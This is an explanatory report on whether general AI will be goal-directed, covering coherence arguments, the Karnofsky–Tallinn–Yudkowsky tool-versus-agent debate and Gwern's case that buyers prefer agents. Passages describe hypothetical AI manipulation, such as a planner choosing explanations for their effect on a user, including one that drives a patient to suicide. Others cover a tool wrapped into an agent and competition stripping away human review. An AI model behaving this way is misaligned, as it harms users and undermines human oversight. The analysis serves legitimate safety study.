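# Will General Intelligences Without Goals Be Built, and Can Separate Capabilities Combine into Agency?

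## The two questions and what "goal" means in them

Whether highly capable AI systems will pursue goals is one of the older disputes in AI safety, the study of how AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. This matters because a system that pursues a goal may do so in ways nobody foresaw, some of them harmful, while a system that only computes answers leaves a person to decide what to do next.

A general intelligence performs well across most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. The first claim in the dispute is that people are unlikely to build general intelligences without goals, because nobody will pay for an intelligence that serves no purpose. The second is that abilities developed separately could combine, without anyone directing the process, into a system that pursues goals. Either claim could be true without the other. If the first is false because buyers are content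 with systems that have no goals, goals might still appear once many such systems operate side by side.

### The funding argument

The argument for the first claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a general intelligence is expensive.
2. People pay for expensive systems only if those systems serve some purpose.
3. Therefore, any general intelligence that people build will have goals.

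Both premises look plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because "purpose" in the second premise refers to something the funders want, while "goals" in the conclusion refers to something the system does. The second premise is close to a truism, since curiosity and prestige are purposes too. For example, a laboratory that builds an enormous text predictor just to see how well it predicts has a purpose.

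A maker's purpose is what the people who fund or use a system want from it, whether or not the system itself pursues anything. An accountant, for example, buys a pocket calculator to get tax returns right, but the calculator pursues nothing. If the accountant types 71 instead of 17, it adds 71, whereas a clerk who wanted the return to be right would query the figure.

To be valid, the argument needs a further premise, and there are two candidates. The first is that a general intelligence cannot serve anybody's purpose unless it has goals. The calculator does narrow tasks for people without having goals, and it is hard to see why breadth alone should change this. The second is that a general intelligence serves purposes better, or more cheaply, if it has goals. This is an empirical claim about costs and markets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, holds something close to it. In *AI safety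 without goal-directed behavior*, he expects economic efficiency to make superintelligent systems goal-directed by default, but adds that this is "not set in stone".

The accountant and the calculator, considered as a pair, pursue a correct tax return because the accountant does. Funders who want a result need a person or a machine to pursue it, and the two premises don't settle which.

### Goals, tools, oracles and agents

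A system is goal-directed if it selects actions because they lead to some outcome, and changes those actions when circumstances change. One can test for this by changing the circumstances. If a road is closed, for example, a driverless taxi takes another road to the same address. The taxi example comes from *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Chai and Railton observe that human operators mostly specify the goals of current AI agents, and that the agents are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The taxi still pursues the address its passenger picks, so the fact that a goal came from outside is no evidence that the system lacks one.

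Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having goals and spending resources on them
- assigning expected value to behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning and self-monitoring over time
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all this without outside control

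A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a similar profile. Systems that recognise handwritten digits, or AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, usually do not count as agents, because they only predict and categorise. AlphaFold is a useful case for the funding argument because it was costly and serves an obvious purpose with a great deal of the first capacity and little or none of the second.

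This report uses "agent" more narrowly, to mean a system that carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, over several steps and with little supervision. Tool AI computes and displays answers or plans and leaves people to act on them. According to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, the term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps. An oracle is a particularly restricted kind of tool that only answers questions.

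"Tool" and "oracle" describe what a system can do to the world, whereas "goal-directed" describes how it selects what it does. An oracle that only answers questions would still be goal-directed if it selected its answers for their effect on the reader. A robot arm that replays a recorded movement acts on the world without having a goal. A funder who orders an oracle therefore restricts the system's outputs but does not rule out a goal.

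### Does intelligence require goals?

If high intelligence by itself entailed goals, every general intelligence would have them whatever its funders wanted, and the gap in the funding argument would not matter. The best-known argument that it does is the coherence argument, which AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed. The argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, and that a highly capable system will not allow this, so it will act as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

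The technical core is expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3 on average. The general theory puts utilities in the place of pounds and the agent's degrees of belief, or credences, in the place of the coin's chances. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*:

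EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s*

Here Cr(*s*) is the credence in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. Mathematicians have proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised this sum if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer some gamble between A and C to B, and B to some other gamble between A and C (continuity). And if it prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both must not change that preference (independence).

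The usual argument that a capable system should satisfy the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A because it pays a lot more, and an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. He prefers A to B for the same reason. For a bribe of $20 each time, the dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic is back to his original contract but has lost $60, and the dean can start again. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with pizza toppings.

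An obvious objection is that a victim who knows the second swap will lead to the third, and so to A at a price, will take C and stop. Gustafsson accepts the objection and changes the order of the offers. In the dean's office version, the dean announces that he will make up to three offers and that the meeting ends when the academic takes one. The academic can first keep A for good by paying $20. If he refuses, he can swap A for B. If he refuses again, he can swap A for C. He now reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer, then, he is choosing between A less $20 and B. If his preference for A over B is worth more than $20, he pays at once because he foresees that refusing would lead him to B, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

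So cyclic preferences can leave even an agent that plans ahead worse off. Shah replies that this tells us very little about goals, because any behaviour fits some utility function. For any system, let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and define U(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then maximises U. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that scores twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence rules out no behaviour, including behaviour without goals. Even the academic could be a maximiser, if he values the whole history of visiting the dean and handing over three bribes. Similarly, a tourist who flies from London to Rome, on to Athens and back to London has paid three fares to end up where she started, but we don't think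 the airline has exploited her, because she values the trip itself.

Gustafsson answers this kind of redescription in his book by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. On his view, it is irrational to care whether one could have kept A for free. That may be a good rule for a theory of rationality, but it needs support as a prediction about machines, since a system's construction can give it preferences that a philosopher would call irrational.

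*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but points out that a system will tend to look goal-directed when a utility function is a useful way to model it. The twitching robot's utility function just copies its behaviour, so nobody could use it to predict anything new. A chess program's utility function has a short description, "win the game", and it predicts moves in positions the program has never met. This seems right, but to conclude that a general intelligence will look goal-directed, one would first have to know that it will resemble the chess program.

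Bales has doubts about the earlier steps as well. He finds money pumps in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk or a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. That is odd behaviour, but it involves no guaranteed loss. (*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and denies that the theorems behind the argument exist.)

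It is also unclear whether capable systems will avoid exploitation in this narrow sense. Bales gives the example of a company board with three members. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but majority voting gives the board cyclic preferences. Such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Fraudsters usually rely on false information, and consistent preferences do not protect against that. Consistency also has drawbacks, because exact maximisation over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable.

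Bales concludes only that the work people put into making AI systems competent will push them closer to being expected utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah that coherence exerts some pressure towards goals. Neither gives a way to measure this pressure. A more direct reason to expect goals is that developers may train a system by scoring the results it achieves, which will tend to eliminate strategies that keep returning to where they started. But whether developers train systems this way depends on what their funders want, which leads back to the missing premise of the funding argument.

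### The second claim

Spontaneous combination occurs when separately developed abilities join into a working whole that nobody designed or ordered. The second claim is that this could produce directed agency, in which a system, either one model or many parts acting as one, pursues a goal over a sustained period.

The things that might combine include skills, services and agents. Skills can combine within a single model. For example, a network might learn arithmetic from some of its training data and French from the rest, then solve a sum in French although the data contained no such sums and no engineer connected the two skills. Separate services can combine because designers join them, as when a company links a translator, a flight search and a payment system so that customers can book trips in their own language. Agents with different owners and tasks can also meet in a network, exchange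 messages and end up doing something together that none of the owners planned. Evidence from one of these settings may not apply to another. A network's ability to do sums in French, for example, is little reason to expect agents with different owners to act together.

A system can also gain a capability without gaining a goal, though the two are easy to confuse. The network that does sums in French has a new skill, but that skill doesn't imply that it pursues anything. The test is again how the system behaves when circumstances change. If the booking system runs its steps in order and stops when a payment fails, combining its parts has added only capability. If it goes on to try other airlines, dates and cards until the customer has a ticket, it is goal-directed, and its goal comes from the designers, who specified what would count as success.

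Parts without agency can form an agent. Chai and Railton point out that agency in the natural world evolved from components that had none, and that an organised group of agents can also be capable of agency itself. This shows that the second claim is possible. It is weaker evidence that the claim is likely for software, because natural selection discarded combinations that did not survive and reproduce over a very long time, and programs that share a network need not go through any comparable filter. Combining agents can also produce a group without consistent aims. In Bales's example, three people with consistent aims form a board whose choices go round in circles.

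When a system appears to support either claim, it helps to ask where its goal came from, what connected its parts, and whether anyone designed the combination. The goal may come from a user's instruction, the score developers used in training, or one part that began using the others. The combination produced a new goal only if the goal came from none of these. A shared network, engineers' code, or a message channel between agents may connect the parts. The combination is often only partly designed, since engineers may build a channel for one use and later find agents using it for another.

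## Google Maps as a model for general AI

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute for GiveWell. Yudkowsky and others at the charity were trying to work out how to give a powerful AI agent a utility function compatible with human interests. Karnofsky doubted that anyone would need the results, because he expected a general intelligence to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. If he was right, people could buy a general intelligence and find it very useful without giving it a goal.

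Karnofsky developed the idea in a phone call and six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and thought the institute's work was important (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

### The planning program

On the call, Karnofsky suggested that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could be dangerous, because a machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check an answer. Karnofsky replied that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight, without rewriting their own code, once programmers knew how to write the procedure down. He thought the same might happen with prediction if people worked out how the human brain turns data into predictions, then ran the same method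 on faster hardware with more data.

On 18 May he wrote the planner out as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
utility = build_utility_function(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
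```

Suppose a mayor wants shorter journeys to work. The program's first line turns her request into a utility function, and Karnofsky assumed only that the program would understand her about as well as a person would. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions, say a tram line, a congestion charge and a second bridge. For each one, `predict` uses a fixed dataset too large for any person to process to estimate how the city would change, and `utility` scores the result. If the scores are 40, 65 and 50, the congestion charge replaces the tram line as the leading action and keeps its place because the bridge scores lower. `report` then displays the charge, broken into steps, with predictions for different dates and assumptions. The mayor can inspect the plan, change her request and run the program again.

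Karnofsky thought `predict` was the only part that had to do more than people and computers already could. He also saw no reason for it to interfere with the world. People don't have to jump off a wall to work out what would happen if they did, and he expected a computer to estimate consequences in the same way.

### Separating calculation from execution

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an essay that appeared on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) defined tools and agents by two steps each:

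- A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Replacing `report` in the last line of the pseudocode with an instruction to execute the action turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky claimed that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate calculating from executing, and that they can do so in most or all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them.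 He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of general AI, but allowed for exceptions, such as a copy of a human mind whose workings nobody understands.

Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but said that it is not driven by maximising a single parameter. The test of changing the circumstances supports him. Suppose the mayor has already rejected a congestion charge twice. An adviser who wanted shorter journeys would recommend the bridge, or propose the charge under another name. Karnofsky's planner displays the charge a third time, because it computes only what would happen if the mayor introduced one. It does not choose what to display based on the effect the display will have. So the planner is not goal-directed, although the mayor and the planner together are, like the accountant and the calculator.

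If an agent is possible, separability is good evidence that the corresponding tool is possible too. It isn't evidence that people will build the tool, because a programmer who can replace `execute` with `report` can also put `execute` back. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong discussion of this part of the essay, pointed out that the technology for a general tool would also work for a general agent.

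### What the planner would have to do

The institute's answer came from Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He counted four "magical" components in the pseudocode, by which he meant that nobody had yet said how they work:

- understanding what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions
- a way of finding good plans without checking every possible one
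- explaining the chosen plan to the user

The planning component is missing because the loop in the pseudocode could not finish. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Google Maps does not check every route either. Yudkowsky said that he would start with A* search, a standard method that always extends the most promising partial route. It ranks a partial route ending at point *n* by

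f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

where g(*n*) is the distance travelled so far and h(*n*) is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight line to the destination. If this is too slow, one can multiply h(*n*) by a weight greater than 1. The search then usually finishes sooner but may miss the shortest route. With a weight of 1.5 and an estimate that never exceeds the true distance, it may return a 30 km route where the shortest is 20 km. The answer therefore depends on the search method as well as on what the user asked for.

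On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a helpful estimate of how far is left to travel, but for many problems nobody has an estimate as good. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to check whether a series of moves solves the puzzle but hard to tell how far a given position is from the solution. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. Computer scientists did this by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing new methods and running them on a cluster of computers, not by using ordinary human planning for longer. To outdo humanity on such problems, a planner would need to do original research and write its own code, so copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware would not be enough.

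Tallinn had put a similar point to Karnofsky as a dilemma. Either the tool is safe only because it falls well short of people in some crucial ability, such as programming, or it seems safe only because people imagine it working on a narrow task. Karnofsky replied that a tool might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. He argued that evolution had refined the human method through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. This is a reason to doubt that the tool would improve itself quickly, but it does not answer the Rubik's Cube example, in which people wrote better algorithms without changing their brains.

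These arguments concern whether anyone could build the planner, and they count against agents almost as much as against tools, because an agent also has to understand a request, predict consequences and find a plan. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a planning tool and an agent would look more alike on the inside than on the outside. A commenter in the *Objection 2* discussion noted that Karnofsky's main claim was that tools would be safer, not that they would be easier to build. A program that invents a new search method can also still print its result and stop.

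But research makes the calculation step much larger. A planner that writes and runs programs does a good deal before the user sees anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later raised a related worry about searches inside tools. The planner may also need data it does not have. Karnofsky's rule kept the dataset fixed, except perhaps for a few simple and safe ways to look things up. If more data would help, the tool recommends collecting it, and people can hand over parts of the process once those parts have proved reliable. This keeps calculation and execution separate, but people have to wait for approval at each round.

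Commenters on Yudkowsky's reply described tools to which his argument largely does not apply. One gave the example of computer vision, in which a program receives an image and returns a label without any person taking part in the computation. A tool that made predictions could work the same way. Another thought that the algorithms in *On Intelligence*, by the engineer Jeff Hawkins, might be quite generally intelligent while still only returning predictions, which people could use or ignore. On this view, Yudkowsky had argued against only the most powerful kind of tool, one that invents its own methods and takes its reader into account.

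This seems right about the argument, but Karnofsky had invited the attack, because he wanted a tool that could design superweapons, cure diseases and solve the institute's research problems for it. By late June 2011, Tallinn had stipulated that the tool could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams, including programming itself, and Karnofsky continued the discussion without objecting. A weaker tool would be less vulnerable to Yudkowsky's points but might not make the institute's work unnecessary. The funding argument, however, concerns any general intelligence that people might pay for, and a broad predictor that invents nothing could still be worth a lot of money.

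### Choosing what to tell the user

Explanation is the one component that a tool needs and an agent can do without. It also raises the most serious doubts about safety.

Google Maps can draw its answer on a map. Yudkowsky compared this with the chess computer Deep Blue recommending a pawn move. The full explanation for that move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a numerical rating. Similarly, if a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. After people have had to take enough answers on trust, the developers may decide to score plans partly by how well users understand them.

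To do that, the program has to predict how a reader will respond to each possible explanation and pick one accordingly. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example he credited to a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. Reading this leads the patient to kill himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

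Changing what the program scores does not obviously help. If it scores only the outcome, it may tell the user something false that leads him to do what it rates as best. If it scores the user's happiness, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky's point was that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a criterion for choosing between suggestions. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

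The example works only if the program scores its messages by their effects, and it is unclear whether Karnofsky's pseudocode does this. A commenter in the *Objection 2* discussion pointed out that `predict` might compute what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. On the first reading, the mayor's planner recommends the congestion charge regardless of how she will react. On the second, her reaction to the screen is part of the outcome, so the program chooses what to display for its effect on her. That would make it goal-directed, with a goal that comes from the utility function it built from her request, and the programmers would have unintentionally given it a way to pursue that goal.

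Karnofsky's remedy was to leave the display of results out of the optimisation. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he applied this to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, then print it and answer questions about it using fixed procedures that didn't maximise anything. It would have no instructions for carrying out the policy. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and implement them by other means.

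Yudkowsky had two objections. The first is specific to AIXI, which predicts only its own future inputs by weighing a vast range of programs. Nobody knows which parts of those programs, if any, represent people or buildings, so a fixed procedure would have nothing to translate. The second applies to any planner. Every action has a huge number of consequences, and a summary has to leave most of them out. If two plans would both rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection, a program with no information about how much music matters to people may not mention the difference. Listing every consequence would take too long, so the program needs some model of what the user cares about to select which ones to report.

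Karnofsky answered that Google Maps has limited inputs too, and that he couldn't understand its raw calculations, yet its interface lets him see what it predicts and roughly why. But another commenter pointed out that people at Google designed this interface. They knew that users would want routes, and decided to draw them on a map. A tool that answers questions in every field would have to work out for itself what to show. The comparison with Google Maps is weakest here, since breadth is what a general intelligence is supposed to add.

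One commenter suggested a compromise in which the program would plan for an imaginary user who always does what it recommends. It would then have no reason to trick anyone. If drugs were the best way to make this user happy, the program would recommend them, and the real user would read the advice and decline. Yudkowsky called the idea ingenious "in a certain sense", but wanted to know how the program would report its reasons, and whether anyone would check that plans for the imaginary user had the same consequences in the real world.

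A tool can become manipulative if its developers score explanations by their effects, but the exchange doesn't show that they must. Developers will be more tempted to do this as the plans become harder to follow. Karnofsky was more worried about the user, who could do harm even with a tool that has no goals of its own. He called the planner "enormously dangerous" because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted.

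### Whether it would stay a tool

Karnofsky believed that tools were the default. He told Tallinn that software had nearly always made predictions and suggestions for people to use, because that was the most useful and the safest way for it to work. He expected that people would not connect a program to something that acts unless they were very confident that this was safe. Google Maps would not drive a car unless somebody connected the car to it, and he thought connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

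Tallinn thought it would be easy to turn such a planner into an agent. He described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the planner for data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Together they form an agent, even though the planner has no goal and the master program has hardly any intelligence. Karnofsky agreed that this extension was probably, though not definitely, trivial. He added that a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body.

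Tallinn's example is an early one of separate parts combining into agency, but it only weakly supports the claim that they could do so without direction. Whoever writes the master program supplies both the goal and the code that connects the parts. Tallinn mentioned that a bug might connect them by accident, but he did not describe how. His example does show that little work remains once somebody has built the planner.

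Competition might give people a motive to build agents. Tallinn expected rival groups to come under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win outright. In his 2012 essay, he added that anyone who ignored ordinary caution in a race for power would also ignore the institute's theories about safe utility functions. He therefore favoured security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable criticism of the institute's plans, but it fails as a defence of the default picture because Karnofsky grants that some people would want agents.

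At the end of the exchange, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that the first general intelligence would be a planning tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of general intelligence. If these three conditions are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the joint probability to reach 99%. At 90% each, the joint probability is 73%. Tallinn put the joint probability below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the restatement was not exactly his position, though it might be close enough for their purposes.

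The number of conditions required also weakens the other side's case. During the original call, Karnofsky pointed out that the institute's work would matter only if a vastly superhuman machine appeared very suddenly and got there by rewriting its own code. By the end, he thought that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would probably use such a system. There was already some evidence about use in 2012, when Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply that a great deal of ordinary software acts without asking anyone first.

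## Trading programs, chess engines and recommenders: why buyers prefer agents

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky gave several examples of software that acts without a person's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots weld, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlook this software because they see only the small part they interact with. In most cases, a person's advice isn't worth the effort of getting it. Programmers mainly keep a person involved where the machine cannot yet do part of the job, as when a mathematician suggests a route to a proof and a theorem prover follows it.

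A LessWrong reader objected that most of these programs are neither tools nor agents in Karnofsky's sense. The objection seems right for a welding robot, which acts but only repeats the movements in its code. Yudkowsky's examples show that buyers will often let a program act without approving each action, but these buyers may still have no use for a system with goals.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the stronger claim that buyers will prefer agents to tools because agents will be better both at acting and at working things out. His agents are autonomous systems that developers train by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely.

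### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument is that buyers prefer agents because they want things done for them. Somebody who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, and a trader has little use for excellent advice on which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. If a person has to approve each action, the process can go no faster than that person.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to show how much this matters. Suppose human review takes a fraction *r* of the total time, and engineers make everything else *s* times faster. Then

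speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/*r*. Suppose a decision takes 10 minutes and review takes five of them. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the decision takes 5.5 minutes, so the process runs about 1.8 times as fast. However fast the machine becomes, the process can't run more than twice as fast. If review takes only one of the 10 minutes, the limit is ten times as fast.

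The gain from removing the reviewer therefore depends on how fast the rest of the process is. Cutting a one-minute review from a 10-minute process raises output by about 11%. But if the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its nine minutes of work take 5.4 seconds, and cutting the review makes the process about 12 times as fast. This is why Gwern expects the pressure to remove people to grow as AI improves. He thinks a firm might even replace a person with a program that is worse in most respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

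The law applies to steps that must happen one after another. An insurer with a thousand unrelated claims can settle more of them per day by hiring more reviewers, even though each claim takes as long as before. But hiring has limits. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was turning their oversight into a formality.

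Extra reviewers don't help in high-frequency trading, where an order has to arrive before a competitor's. A former trader told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie about a colleague who had confused a plus sign with a minus sign in a program, which then kept doubling its trading positions. The colleague took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, and by then the firm had lost $3 million. The firm had removed an automated check that would have caught the error much sooner, because it was losing to faster competitors. Competition can therefore lead firms to remove software safeguards as well as human reviewers.

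### How long people remained useful in chess

Human-plus-computer chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink as machines improve. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used a chess program, or engine, to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the players, often not grandmasters, left most of the play to engines and picked between the engines' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. Eventually, people mainly prepared the openings.

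*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which human-machine teams did better than the best people and the best machines playing alone. The engines were already stronger than any person, but players reported that they could identify their own relative advantages. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recounts that Kasparov, the former world champion, found that people who coordinated several engines well could make up for being weaker players.

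The same review warns against comparing a human-machine team only with the unaided person. A grandmaster with an engine will beat a grandmaster without one, but may lose to the engine alone. A firm deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare the team with the machine alone, and the answer may change as the machine improves.

Shoresh also simulated such teams by combining Maia, a network that imitates human play, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. He found a high potential for synergy in principle, which is some evidence that a weaker, human-like player can add to a stronger engine's play. But this gives a buyer less reason to keep a person, since Maia is also a program.

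A chess engine that suggests moves already searches for ways to win. Letting it play the moves removes the person's veto but leaves the search unchanged. So although chess supports the claim that people become less useful as reviewers, it doesn't show that buyers had to add a goal to get a better product.

### What YouTube changed

In Gwern's YouTube example, nobody was approving recommendations in the first place. He describes the company as upgrading from a system that predicted the next video a user would watch to one that used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Such a system has a policy, π(*a* | *s*), which is the probability of recommending video *a* to a user in state *s*. After each recommendation, training changes the policy in proportion to

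*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *R* is the reward that followed and the second factor is the direction of change that makes the same recommendation more likely. At YouTube, *R* added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. A recommendation could therefore earn credit for what somebody watched later that evening, which a system that predicts only the next video ignores. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead author called this YouTube's "largest single launch improvement" for two years, and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state".

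Records of past recommendations depend on what the old system tended to show, which can bias a new system that learns from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that YouTube's engineers used to show this, as well as their live tests. The simulation has ten videos, where video *i* has a reward of *i*. The old system shows video *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55, so it shows the worst video most often. Without correction, the new system learns to choose each video in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it. It picks the best video only 4.5% of the time, and picks videos 5 and 6 each 13.6% of the time. The remedy is to multiply each update by the new policy's probability of making that recommendation, divided by the old system's probability. The new system then settles on the best video.

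The live test results were less dramatic than the talk. The survey points out that they were changes of under 1% in watch time, and that they came from testing components rather than replacing YouTube's recommender. The largest gain, 0.85%, came from adapting the correction to pages that show many videos at once. The ordinary correction had no measurable effect on watch time, although people viewed 0.53% more videos. None of these tests compared reinforcement learning with plain prediction, so they don't measure how much YouTube gained from the change that interests Gwern. The model was also only one of many that selected candidate videos for a separate system to rank. Still, even a fraction of a percent may be worth a lot to a company of YouTube's size.

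YouTube has since moved part of the way back towards prediction. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe a language model that now helps select candidate videos there. Engineers train it to predict which video a user clicked on next, and give each click a handcrafted reward *r*. Training changes the model in proportion to

*r* × ∇ log P(clicked video | user's history)

This has the same form as the REINFORCE update without the correction for data collected under earlier policies. In practice, the main difference is what the reward covers. A model rewarded only for the click learns to predict high-scoring clicks, but if the reward covers the next several hours, it learns to recommend videos for their later effects. Whether a recommender counts as a predictor or an agent can therefore depend on how its engineers score it.

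Researchers in the field still use reinforcement learning. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies it to rewards over a whole session, using only recorded data. Buyers have adopted both predictors and agents as recommenders, so agents have not simply replaced predictors.

### Whether agency improves inference

Gwern's second argument, which he considers more important, is that a system will often reach a better answer if it can choose which data to gather and how long to spend on a problem.

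Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100°C at which a vaccine spoils. If it picks temperatures at random, it needs roughly 1,000 tests to locate the threshold to within about 0.1°C. If it tests 50°C first, then 25°C or 75°C depending on the result, and keeps halving the remaining range, it needs only 10. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random choices, but only to log(1/ε) with well-chosen ones. Gwern cites this result from research on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from.

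He finds similar choices at many levels of a system. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the relevant parts of an input. Other networks decide how long to keep computing, with a small penalty for each extra step so they stop once the answer is good enough. Programs can also choose their own training examples, learning rates and even designs. At the outermost level, a system acts on an environment and learns from the result. For example, a record of random robot-arm movements might contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the record could not learn to pick anything up. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess and use the result to improve.

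AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can fail badly against strategies so poor that no recorded player would have tried them. Gwern admits that adding all these choices makes systems harder to build and can require far more training computation, but he expects them to perform better in the end.

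He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If *T* is the set of things a tool can do, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the value of the result, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

An agent can do at least as well as a tool, and better where actions help. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are unhelpful, and that its horizon is long enough for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses. He grants that someone might accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

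The inequality is correct, but it compares the best agent with the best tool, whereas a buyer gets whichever system training produces. *V* also has to include everything the buyer cares about. A program with permission to trade can do whatever an advisory program can, but it can also bankrupt the firm before anyone stops it. If the developers train it on a score that leaves out this risk, the larger set of actions may make the buyer worse off.

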